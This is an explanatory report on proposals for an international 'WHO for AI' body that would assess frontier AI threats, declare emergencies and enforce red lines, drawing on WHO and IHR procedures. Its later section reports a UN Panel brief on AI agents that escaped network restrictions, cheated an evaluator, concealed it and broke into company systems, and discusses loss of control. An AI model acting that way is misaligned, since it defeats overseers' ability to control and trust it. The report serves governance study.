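# A World Health Organization for AI: assessing frontier threats and enforcing red lines

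## What would a WHO for AI be?

A "WHO for AI" is a proposed international organisation that would judge how dangerous the most advanced AI systems are, warn governments when a danger becomes urgent, and help enforce limits on AI that states have agreed to. The name refers to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency through which governments deal with disease across borders. As of December 2026, no such body exists for AI.

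On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says its purpose is to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to test models, declare emergencies or penalise anyone. A proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries comes closer to a WHO for AI. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, these governments want common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

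### Three jobs

A WHO for AI would assess threats from frontier AI, raise the alarm and enforce red lines. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 and no longer is. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) observed in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University, that a model at the frontier one year was outdated and widely accessible the next. The body would therefore have to keep updating which models and systems it covers.

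A threat assessment sets out experts' judgement of how likely and how severe a harm from an AI system is, along with their evidence. Suppose a new model gives good practical advice on growing a dangerous virus. Assessors would estimate how much that advice improves an amateur's chances of success, how many people might die if the amateur succeeded, and how well the test results support each estimate.

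Raising the alarm means telling governments, with some authority, that they face a danger they cannot handle separately. The WHO does this under the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules that require states to report disease threats to it. Its Director-General can then formally declare a "public health emergency of international concern", as happened with COVID-19 in January 2020. An AI equivalent might make a similar declaration after the theft of a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone with a copy to run the model.

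A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that an agreement bans. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whose main red line is the weaponisation of AI, including weapons that kill without meaningful human control. If the agreement bans a capability, it also needs a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability that triggers a set duty, such as testing or a halt. A treaty might require a developer to stop training a model once it can copy itself to outside computers in half of all test runs.

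Someone other than the developer must then check whether it complies, which is called verification. Inspectors could, for example, go through a data centre's records to see what its chips were used for. Enforcement means penalising whoever crosses a red line, or stopping them physically or legally. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries that lack an international certificate, much as they refuse flights from places the world's aviation agency has not certified.

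These jobs call for very different amounts of power. Experts with good access to the models can assess threats. A reliable alarm also requires a duty to report, and a person or committee with the authority to decide when to sound it. Enforcement requires states that will punish rule-breakers, even rich and well-armed ones. Some proposals stop well short of enforcement. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary on the National University of Singapore's AI site, proposes that an international agency build a global evidence base, set common standards for testing and incident reporting, help national regulators and host a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks. A coalition of willing states could begin such work without a universal treaty.

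### What kind of organisation the WHO is

The WHO is an organisation of states rather than a panel of medical experts. Delegates from its member states vote in the World Health Assembly, and a permanent staff under the Director-General carries out their decisions. Scientific advisory groups work within this structure. The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, for example, recommends how countries should use vaccines, but its members do not run the WHO and their recommendations are not binding.

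A scientific panel on AI can publish findings, but only an agreement among states can oblige a state to report something it would rather hide. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) traces how the WHO gained the ability to impose such obligations. Article 21 of its constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations to prevent the international spread of disease. Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, each state must monitor health hazards on its territory and notify the WHO of events that may be international emergencies. According to the paper, the WHO has only the emergency authority that states have delegated to it.

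The comparison can also make the WHO sound more powerful than it is. The WHO cannot fine a government that conceals an outbreak, send in investigators without consent or reopen a border that a member has closed against its advice. It relies on publicity, expertise and the disapproval of other members. An AI body that enforced red lines would therefore be doing something the WHO hardly does.

### The rival templates

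Four other institutions are often cited as models for an AI body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science for governments and makes no rules. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked how the IPCC combines many independent risk models into one view, but warned that its consensus procedure exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates.

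The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert civilian material into weapons, a model that appeals to people who want outside inspection of AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and relies on national authorities to apply and enforce them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for US brokerage firms and disciplines them under a federal regulator's supervision. An AI version would similarly have companies police their own industry.

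Ho and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, approached the choice from the other end. They listed eight functions that AI might require at international level, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips, and only then grouped them into four types of institution:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities, as the IPCC does for climate.
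- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced AI, on the lines of the vaccine alliance Gavi.
- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, like the particle physics laboratory CERN.

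They found a problem with each. The commission would have little settled research to summarise, whereas a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. The governance organisation might set standards too slowly. The collaborative could spread dangerous technology along with the useful kind, and the safety project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed.

The WHO combines roles that this scheme assigns to different institutions. It gives scientific advice like the commission, adopts common rules like the governance organisation, and helps distribute vaccines. Its best-known act, declaring an emergency, is not listed separately among the eight functions.

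Maas and Villalobos do accommodate it in their scheme, which sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by function. The table sets a common example of each model beside the WHO's nearest activity. This report added the comparison with the WHO.

| Model in *International AI Institutions* | Common example | What the WHO does of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Expert groups weigh evidence, for instance on vaccines |
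| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, G20 | Member states adopt non-binding codes, such as the 1981 code on marketing baby formula |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization, ICAO | The IHR give states common duties to detect and report |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Very little |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Emergency declarations |
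| International joint research | CERN | Coordination of some trials, as with COVID-19 treatments |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Help for poorer countries in obtaining vaccines and medicines |

The WHO thus fits six of the seven models at least in part, though its research role is small. It is weakest in enforcement, where Maas and Villalobos found proposals for AI "particularly widespread and prevalent", many of them for some sort of "IAEA for AI". It has most to offer in emergency response, where they found relatively few proposals. This mismatch partly explains why the IAEA, rather than the WHO, became the usual comparison.

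### Who has compared AI governance with the WHO

The nuclear comparison became popular in 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an authority like the IAEA, able to inspect systems and require audits. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, as TIME reported that September. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) records that academics, companies and states were making the same suggestion. It also sets out the usual objections that experts disagree about the risk, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that the IAEA has itself failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a recent plan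 by Robinson envisages talks between the United States and China leading to an initial International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028.

Climate institutions have also long served as a model for AI proposals. France and Canada first conceived what became the Global Partnership on AI as an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI" in 2018, and Maas and Villalobos list several later proposals modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

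The WHO comparison is more recent and less developed. In 2023 Maas and Villalobos listed the WHO's emergency declaration among promising examples that writers on AI had "not yet invoked". The comparison appeared in November 2025 in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being*, a report co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The report draws lessons from the WHO, the IAEA, the IPCC and the World Trade Organization, and singles out the IHR as a legally binding framework for reporting epidemics and tracing their source across borders. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, cites the WHO once as a precedent in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) but bases the argument on other institutions. A *BMJ* article on AI and planetary health, which the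 health forum HIFA reposted, suggests instead that the WHO might change its own role and constitution to deal with AI and the environmental crisis.

Other writers have probably made the comparison too, but mostly in passing, and none in nearly as much detail as the nuclear literature.

The most detailed borrowing is from the IHR's short list of diseases, including smallpox, that a state must always report, even if there is only one case. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) adapted this list to AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Three events on their list would call for immediate international escalation before anyone had been harmed: an AI system's assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. They tested this list and seven further criteria on ten incidents. Under these criteria,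 five incidents needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed no international response.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI was plainly a cause, and worked poorly for harm that is always present at a low level. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. An alarm designed for outbreaks would either always be on or never go off, because this kind of harm has no first case and no end. They propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm instead. Health agencies face much the same choice with diseases that never go away, so the problem lies more with this kind of alarm than with the overall comparison between AI and public health.

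### Copying the whole or borrowing the parts

Hausenloy and Dennis, who examined the IAEA, CERN, ICAO and the IPCC, argue that nobody can "copy-paste" an existing institution to deal with frontier AI. IAEA-style inspectors would have no agreed standard for auditing a model. ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, by which time frontier models have advanced. The IPCC, which Hausenloy and Dennis thought the most promising first step, cannot make anyone act on its reports. These organisations also deal mainly with states, while private companies build the leading models.

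Most of this applies to the WHO, though they did not examine it. The WHO is also an organisation of states with no direct authority over companies, and its members can take years to agree on new rules.

Their answer was to combine the strengths of several models. Amandeep Gill, then the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy and a historian of nuclear security, took a similar view, telling TIME, "I don't believe there's a cut and paste". He thought international control could expand later if the risk grew. Huang describes the different types of organisation as components to be integrated. Maas and Villalobos recommend studying hybrids, including a forum that combines scientific assessment, political agreement and possibly emergency response. The WHO has operated with roughly that combination for decades, which is the best reason to study it alongside the more familiar templates. Hatz adds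 that an analogy can be useful even between very different fields, because it also helps to know which methods would fail for AI.

Borrowing functions one by one also has a weakness, because each function depends on the legal arrangements around it. The IAEA's inspectors rely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and even so their powers took decades to build. The agency dates from 1957, its first safeguards document from 1961, the treaty from 1968 and the protocol that strengthened verification from 1997. The WHO's list of reportable diseases likewise depends on a duty to report. An AI body could adapt the list quickly, as Gomez and colleagues have shown, but reporting would be voluntary unless states or companies were obliged to do it.

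Enforcement is harder still, because the WHO has little enforcement power to copy. Hausenloy and Dennis argue that a UN institution should focus on norms and consensus rather than technical regulation, because the UN lacks both the expertise and the authority over private developers. Anyone who wants the body to enforce red lines has to answer that argument and look outside the WHO for ways to enforce them.

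## How does the WHO assess threats, raise alarms and make rules?

The WHO draws its powers from its constitution, which 61 states signed in July 1946, and from the International Health Regulations (IHR), which its members adopted under that constitution.

### Who decides

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) divides WHO's work among three bodies. The World Health Assembly meets every year, sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. The Assembly elects 34 states to the Executive Board for three-year terms, and each state should appoint a member who is technically qualified in health. The Board meets at least twice a year, prepares the Assembly's agenda and carries out its decisions. It can also authorise the Director-General to act against an epidemic without waiting for the next Assembly. The Secretariat is WHO's permanent staff, led by the Director-General.

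Article 37 of the WHO's constitution forbids the Director-General and the staff to take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. This protection matters most in an emergency, because the Director-General alone decides whether to declare one. The protection is limited because the states that might dislike a declaration also choose the Director-General and control the budget.

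### Three ways to make rules

Under Article 19 of the constitution, the Assembly can adopt a convention, which is a treaty, by a two-thirds vote. The treaty binds only the states that accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Under Article 20, however, every member must act on the question of acceptance within 18 months and give its reasons if it declines. The Assembly first used this power in 2003, for a treaty on tobacco control.

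Article 21, the basis for the IHR, allows regulations on only five subjects: measures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases, standards for diagnostic tests, standards for medicines and similar products, and the advertising and labelling of those products. Under Article 22, regulations come into force for every member after due notice, except for members that reject them or register reservations before a deadline. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by the regulations, whereas it would not be bound by a convention under Article 19.

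Article 23 lets the Assembly make recommendations on any matter within the WHO's field. They bind nobody.

The WHO has recently used both of its binding tools to prepare for pandemics, and they have moved at very different speeds. In June 2024 the Assembly adopted amendments to the IHR. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) began the period for objections on 19 September 2024. Most governments had ten months to object, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for those that had not.

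The United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, reported that a few other states also rejected them, mainly citing national sovereignty, and called the rejections misguided. Four states had refused an earlier set of amendments in 2022, so they had a later timetable for the new ones. Letting states opt out keeps reluctant ones in the system, but different versions of the rules then apply to different countries.

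The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty under Article 19, has taken longer. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025, but states cannot sign and ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them.

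According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogen sequences. Developing countries would then share their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Negotiators did not finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing in time for the May 2026 Assembly, and failed again in July. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

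The opt-out procedure explains only part of this difference. The amendments mostly adjusted rules already in force since 2007, while the annex would decide who gets scarce and valuable products. Still, an AI body with a similar power could update its list of reportable events without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve each change. Its founding treaty would have to grant that power and name the subjects it covers.

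### Judging a hazard apart from the response

The WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) in Lyon, separates the scientific question of whether something is dangerous from the political question of what to do about it. IARC distinguishes a hazard, which is an agent that can cause cancer under some circumstances, from a risk, which is the amount of cancer to expect from a given exposure to it. Its evaluations, the *IARC Monographs*, identify hazards. Governments and other bodies then decide on limits, warnings or bans.

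For each evaluation, IARC convenes a working group of independent scientists to review the published research. They separately grade the evidence from studies of people, studies of laboratory animals and work on the biological mechanism, then combine the grades to place the agent in one of four groups: carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). Sufficient evidence of cancer in people is enough on its own for Group 1. Representatives of health agencies may attend the meeting but take no part in the evaluation.

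The groups rank the strength of the evidence and give little indication of the size of the danger. In 2015 a working group of 22 scientists put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking. Estimates that the WHO cited at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, and about a million to tobacco.

The sweetener aspartame went through both stages in 2023. IARC classed it as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence. A separate expert committee on food additives, which the WHO runs with the UN's food agency, looked at how much people consume and left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed it.

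Many people understandably found these two announcements confusing, and critics of IARC argue that its labels alarm the public about small risks. But the scientists in a working group can reach a finding without having to defend the policy that might follow. A similar panel for AI could find that a model can help an amateur grow a virus. Governments would decide separately whether they should block the model's release. That decision would also depend on who could use the model and how well its safeguards worked.

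### What a government must report

IARC's scientists can take months to prepare an evaluation. Under the IHR, officials have to judge a threat within days, and the government of the country where it appears makes the first judgement.

Each state must run a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Local health workers pass reports of unusual illness or death up to national officials, who must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. They do this with the "decision instrument", a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations.

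The diseases that a government must report even from a single case skip most of the chart. They are smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus and any new subtype of human influenza. Cholera, plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases have spread quickly across borders before, so officials must always put an outbreak of one of them through four questions. They must do the same with any other event that might concern other countries, even if they do not know its cause:

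- Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Otherwise it waits and reassesses when it knows more. Suppose forty guests at a hotel fall badly ill with a common form of food poisoning. If the hotel made the food itself, officials might answer yes only to the first question, and would not have to report the outbreak. They would have to report it if the food came from a factory that exports it, because they would then also answer yes to the third question.

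Annex 2 lists circumstances that favour answering yes, such as infections among health workers or an outbreak in a crowded area, but sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. The instrument can therefore be applied to a disease that nobody has seen before. The lack of a minimum also lets a reluctant government convince itself that the answer is no.

The 2024 amendments narrowed that room slightly. Annex 2 now expressly covers clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. Under Article 8, a government with too little information to complete the chart now "should", rather than "may", keep the WHO informed. Article 7 requires governments to share information about unexpected events whatever their origin, so the duty covers laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks.

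### When the news comes from elsewhere

Governments do not always report promptly, and Article 9 lets the WHO use other sources, such as press reports or messages from doctors. Before acting on such a report, the WHO must ask the government concerned to confirm it. Article 10 gives that government 24 hours to reply and share the information it has.

The IHR call this exchange "verification", although the answer comes from the government itself. In arms control, the word usually means that outsiders check.

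Other countries provide a better check. A state must, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours when it finds evidence of a health risk abroad, in the form of infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods that have crossed a border. One sick traveller at a foreign airport can reveal an outbreak that the traveller's government has concealed.

The WHO must also offer to help the government assess the event, including on site. If the government declines, the WHO can tell other states what it knows. Since the 2024 amendments, it should do so when the danger is great enough; before, this was optional. Unless a government has declined help, the WHO generally doesn't share what that government has notified with other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally or found that local control is likely to fail. This confidentiality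 gives governments a reason to be frank early on, but it can leave their neighbours less time to prepare.

### Declaring an emergency

The regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A Director-General who thinks such an emergency exists first consults the government of the affected country, and the two have 48 hours to agree.

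An Emergency Committee then gives its advice. The Director-General picks its members from a standing list of experts, and they should include at least one nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee but cannot ask to postpone the meeting. The committee advises on what countries should do and, if that state disputes that there is an emergency, on whether there is one. The Director-General makes the final decision, so the affected state has no veto. The Director-General must also publish the committee's views, which makes it harder to ignore them quietly.

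The procedure moved quickly in May 2026. Tasamba's *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola on 15 May. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that by the next day one Congolese province had 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and two infected travellers had reached Uganda's capital. WHO's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026) states that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 17 May after consulting both governments, that the committee met on 19 May and agreed, and that Tedros issued recommendations three days later.

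These "temporary recommendations" are the main product of a declaration. The IHR define them as non-binding advice, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. In the first set, WHO advised Congo and Uganda to activate their emergency centres and coordinate the response at the highest level of government. WHO's *Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) describes the August update, which gave Congo more detailed guidance on finding cases and added advice on mass gatherings and travel within the country. WHO issued a further update in late November (WHO, 2026).

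By then the epidemic was much larger. Congo and Uganda had 134 confirmed cases in late May. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths by mid-August. On 17 November WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

Tedros said in August that the virus had "a big head start", and the hundreds of suspected cases at the time of the declaration support this. The strain, Bundibugyo virus, had no approved vaccine. Congo's health minister pointed out that its early symptoms are less distinctive, so people stay in their communities longer before seeking care. A formal alarm within two days could not make up for late detection or the lack of a vaccine.

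Since the 2024 amendments, the Director-General can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the ordinary emergency. Think Global Health (2024) traces the change to COVID-19, when the IHR had no definition of a pandemic and countries were slow to respond. To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all this. It must also require rapid, coordinated action by governments and the rest of society. Tedros found that the Ebola epidemic did not meet this test. Although a pandemic emergency is the higher level of alert, the amended articles on recommendations and international assistance treat both levels alike.

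### How the system handled COVID-19

In its first month, COVID-19 tested nearly every step of this procedure.

| Date | What happened | Step under the IHR |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases of pneumonia, and WHO staff find it online | An unofficial report (Article 9) |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for confirmation | Request for verification (Article 10) |
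| 3 January | China gives the WHO information on 44 cases | Article 10 allows 24 hours for available information |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all member states | Sharing of information (Article 11) |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | Evidence of international spread |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus passes between people | Further evidence for the risk assessment |
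| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and divides, and Tedros declares no emergency | Committee's advice (Articles 48 and 49) |
| 30 January | The committee meets again and advises a declaration, and Tedros makes one | Emergency declaration (Article 12) |

The WHO learned of the outbreak from a public website before China formally notified it, so the WHO's power to use unofficial reports was useful within a day. Progress then slowed because the agency depended on China for facts about how the virus spread.

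The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed these events at the World Health Assembly's request. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired the panel. Its report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that Tedros could have declared an emergency eight days earlier, after the committee's first meeting. It also found that the IHR hinder rapid action more than they help it, because the WHO must consult and confirm at each stage while a virus spreads quickly.

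On 22 January, some committee members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the only choices were a full emergency or none. The 2024 amendments added a level above the existing emergency, but none below it for a threat that is still uncertain.

An earlier declaration might have changed little. The panel called February 2020 a "lost month" because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the WHO had declared an emergency. Those weeks of waiting matter more than the WHO's eight-day delay, although nobody can know how governments would have reacted to an earlier warning.

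The panel recommended that the WHO be allowed to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators to any site at short notice. In 2024, governments granted neither power in full. The WHO must still consult the affected state before acting on an unofficial report, and its experts need an invitation.

### Do governments follow the rules and the advice?

The duty to report outbreaks achieves little if a country cannot detect them. When the current IHR took effect in June 2007, states had five years to build the necessary laboratories, staff and reporting systems. In *The International Health Regulations*, a review of the rules and their record, Gostin and Katz (2016) found that by November 2014 only 64 states had told the WHO that they had done so. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their position. Because states assessed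 themselves, the number that had actually built these systems was probably lower than 64.

The WHO usually advises against closing borders, but Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets states impose stricter measures than it recommends. These measures must be based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative would. A state that turns travellers away, or delays them for more than a day, must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours unless the WHO has recommended the measure. The WHO may then ask the state to reconsider.

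For *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2017) searched for the travel restrictions that countries had announced during the West African epidemic and compared them with the WHO's advice. They found that 58 countries, about three in ten, had exceeded or disregarded that advice. The figure is approximate because the search may have missed unpublished measures and could not show how strictly border officials applied the published ones.

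In January 2020 the WHO advised against limiting travel and trade in response to COVID-19. By late April, the UN World Tourism Organization found travel restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked, and 45% had wholly or partly closed their borders to tourists. These restrictions were not necessarily breaches of the IHR, because the virus had spread around the world by then and some of the measures may well have met the conditions of Article 43.

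States that ignored the advice were not necessarily wrong about the science. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) modelled China's closure of Wuhan and estimated that it delayed the epidemic inside mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. Travel restrictions can give governments more time to respond, which helps if they use it.

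Governments again restricted travel against WHO advice in May 2026. The WHO advised countries not to close their borders over Ebola, arguing that travellers would switch to informal crossings where nobody could screen them. The United States, which had left the WHO that January, barred people who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. It first exempted permanent residents but later included them, according to IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026). The WHO had not recorded the virus in South Sudan. Canada suspended visas for residents of the three countries, and Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had recently travelled through Congo. Tasamba reported that Tedros urged governments to reconsider and warned that such measures could discourage countries from reporting cases openly.

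All these studies concern travel, where governments announce what they do. Compliance with the duty to notify is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the outbreaks that governments successfully concealed.

### No inspection without consent, and no sanctions

Articles 10 and 13 let the WHO offer to send experts, but a government can refuse them. The WHO can then only tell other states what it has learned and keep pressing for access.

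The IHR set no penalties either. States in a dispute should negotiate, or they may jointly ask the Director-General to help settle it. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have agreed to it in advance. A dispute between a state and the WHO goes to the Assembly. The 2024 amendments created a committee to help states carry out the regulations, but under WHO's text, it works in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way.

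The constitution's one sanction is in Article 7, which lets the Assembly suspend a member's vote and the services it receives if the member fails to pay its dues, or in "other exceptional circumstances". The Assembly suspended South Africa's vote in 1964 over apartheid. In principle it could do the same to a government that hid an epidemic, but losing a vote would hurt that government much less than the collapse in tourism and trade that reporting the epidemic can cause.

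A country can lose far more by being open. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later known as Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating elsewhere. A government can thus expect swift losses if it reports an outbreak, and there is no fine for failing to report one. A state that had to report the theft of a frontier AI model would face a similar choice, with the secrets and reputation of one of its leading companies at stake.

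## Who already assesses frontier-AI threats internationally?

A government that discovered such a theft today would have no worldwide body to notify, but three international groups assess the dangers of frontier AI: a UN panel of 40 experts, a team that writes a yearly report started by the British government, and a network of government testing institutes.

### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Governments may nominate candidates, but members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose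 their conflicts of interest.

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel, according to the Inquirer. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over objections from the United States, which called the selection "nontransparent" and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Two members are nevertheless American, and two are Chinese. The members elected Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

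The Panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The Panel describes the report as a broad consensus, so no member has to endorse every point. Governments do not approve it. The report covers seven fields, including the economy, education, human rights and child safety, as well as the risks of advanced AI.

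For a WHO-style body, the most important finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel wrote that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic".

The Panel cannot fill this gap. Under its founding resolution, it synthesises existing research and has no right to obtain a model or inspect a company's records. The resolution also excludes military AI, so the Panel has left out military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. It could assess how much a model helps an amateur to grow a virus, but not how much the model helps a state's weapons programme.

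### The brief on loss of control

The resolution also lets the Panel publish "thematic briefs" whenever it thinks them necessary. The first, released on 21 September 2026, was about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

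*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of a brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, restrict or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions for it: the system has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that lets it do so. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

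The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and presents these methods as options for governments. It makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The Panel drew its evidence from disclosures by two companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

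This brief is the closest thing to a WHO alarm that the three groups have published. The Panel chose the subject itself, needed no one's permission to publish, and released the text as world leaders met in New York. But the brief appeared about two months after the activity ended, which is far too slow for an emergency warning, even if it is quick for a scientific review.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel warned of the wrong thing. They say the agents did what their training rewarded, and that OpenAI's security and oversight were at fault. In their view, the Panel treated a matter of corporate liability as a technical problem. They also object to the Panel using the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible in context.

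The first criticism is partly unfair, since the Panel called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. It also discussed civil liability, though it focused on the difficulties of applying it to advanced AI. The second criticism concerns a real scientific dispute. In its July report, the Panel itself had called such written reasoning promising for detecting dangerous behaviour, if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Tucker and colleagues do show that a panel without the right to recommend policy still has considerable influence, because it chooses which incident to study and how to describe its cause.

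### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. The Panel presents its annual report there, but nobody votes on its findings. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, and they choose the main topics and write a summary.

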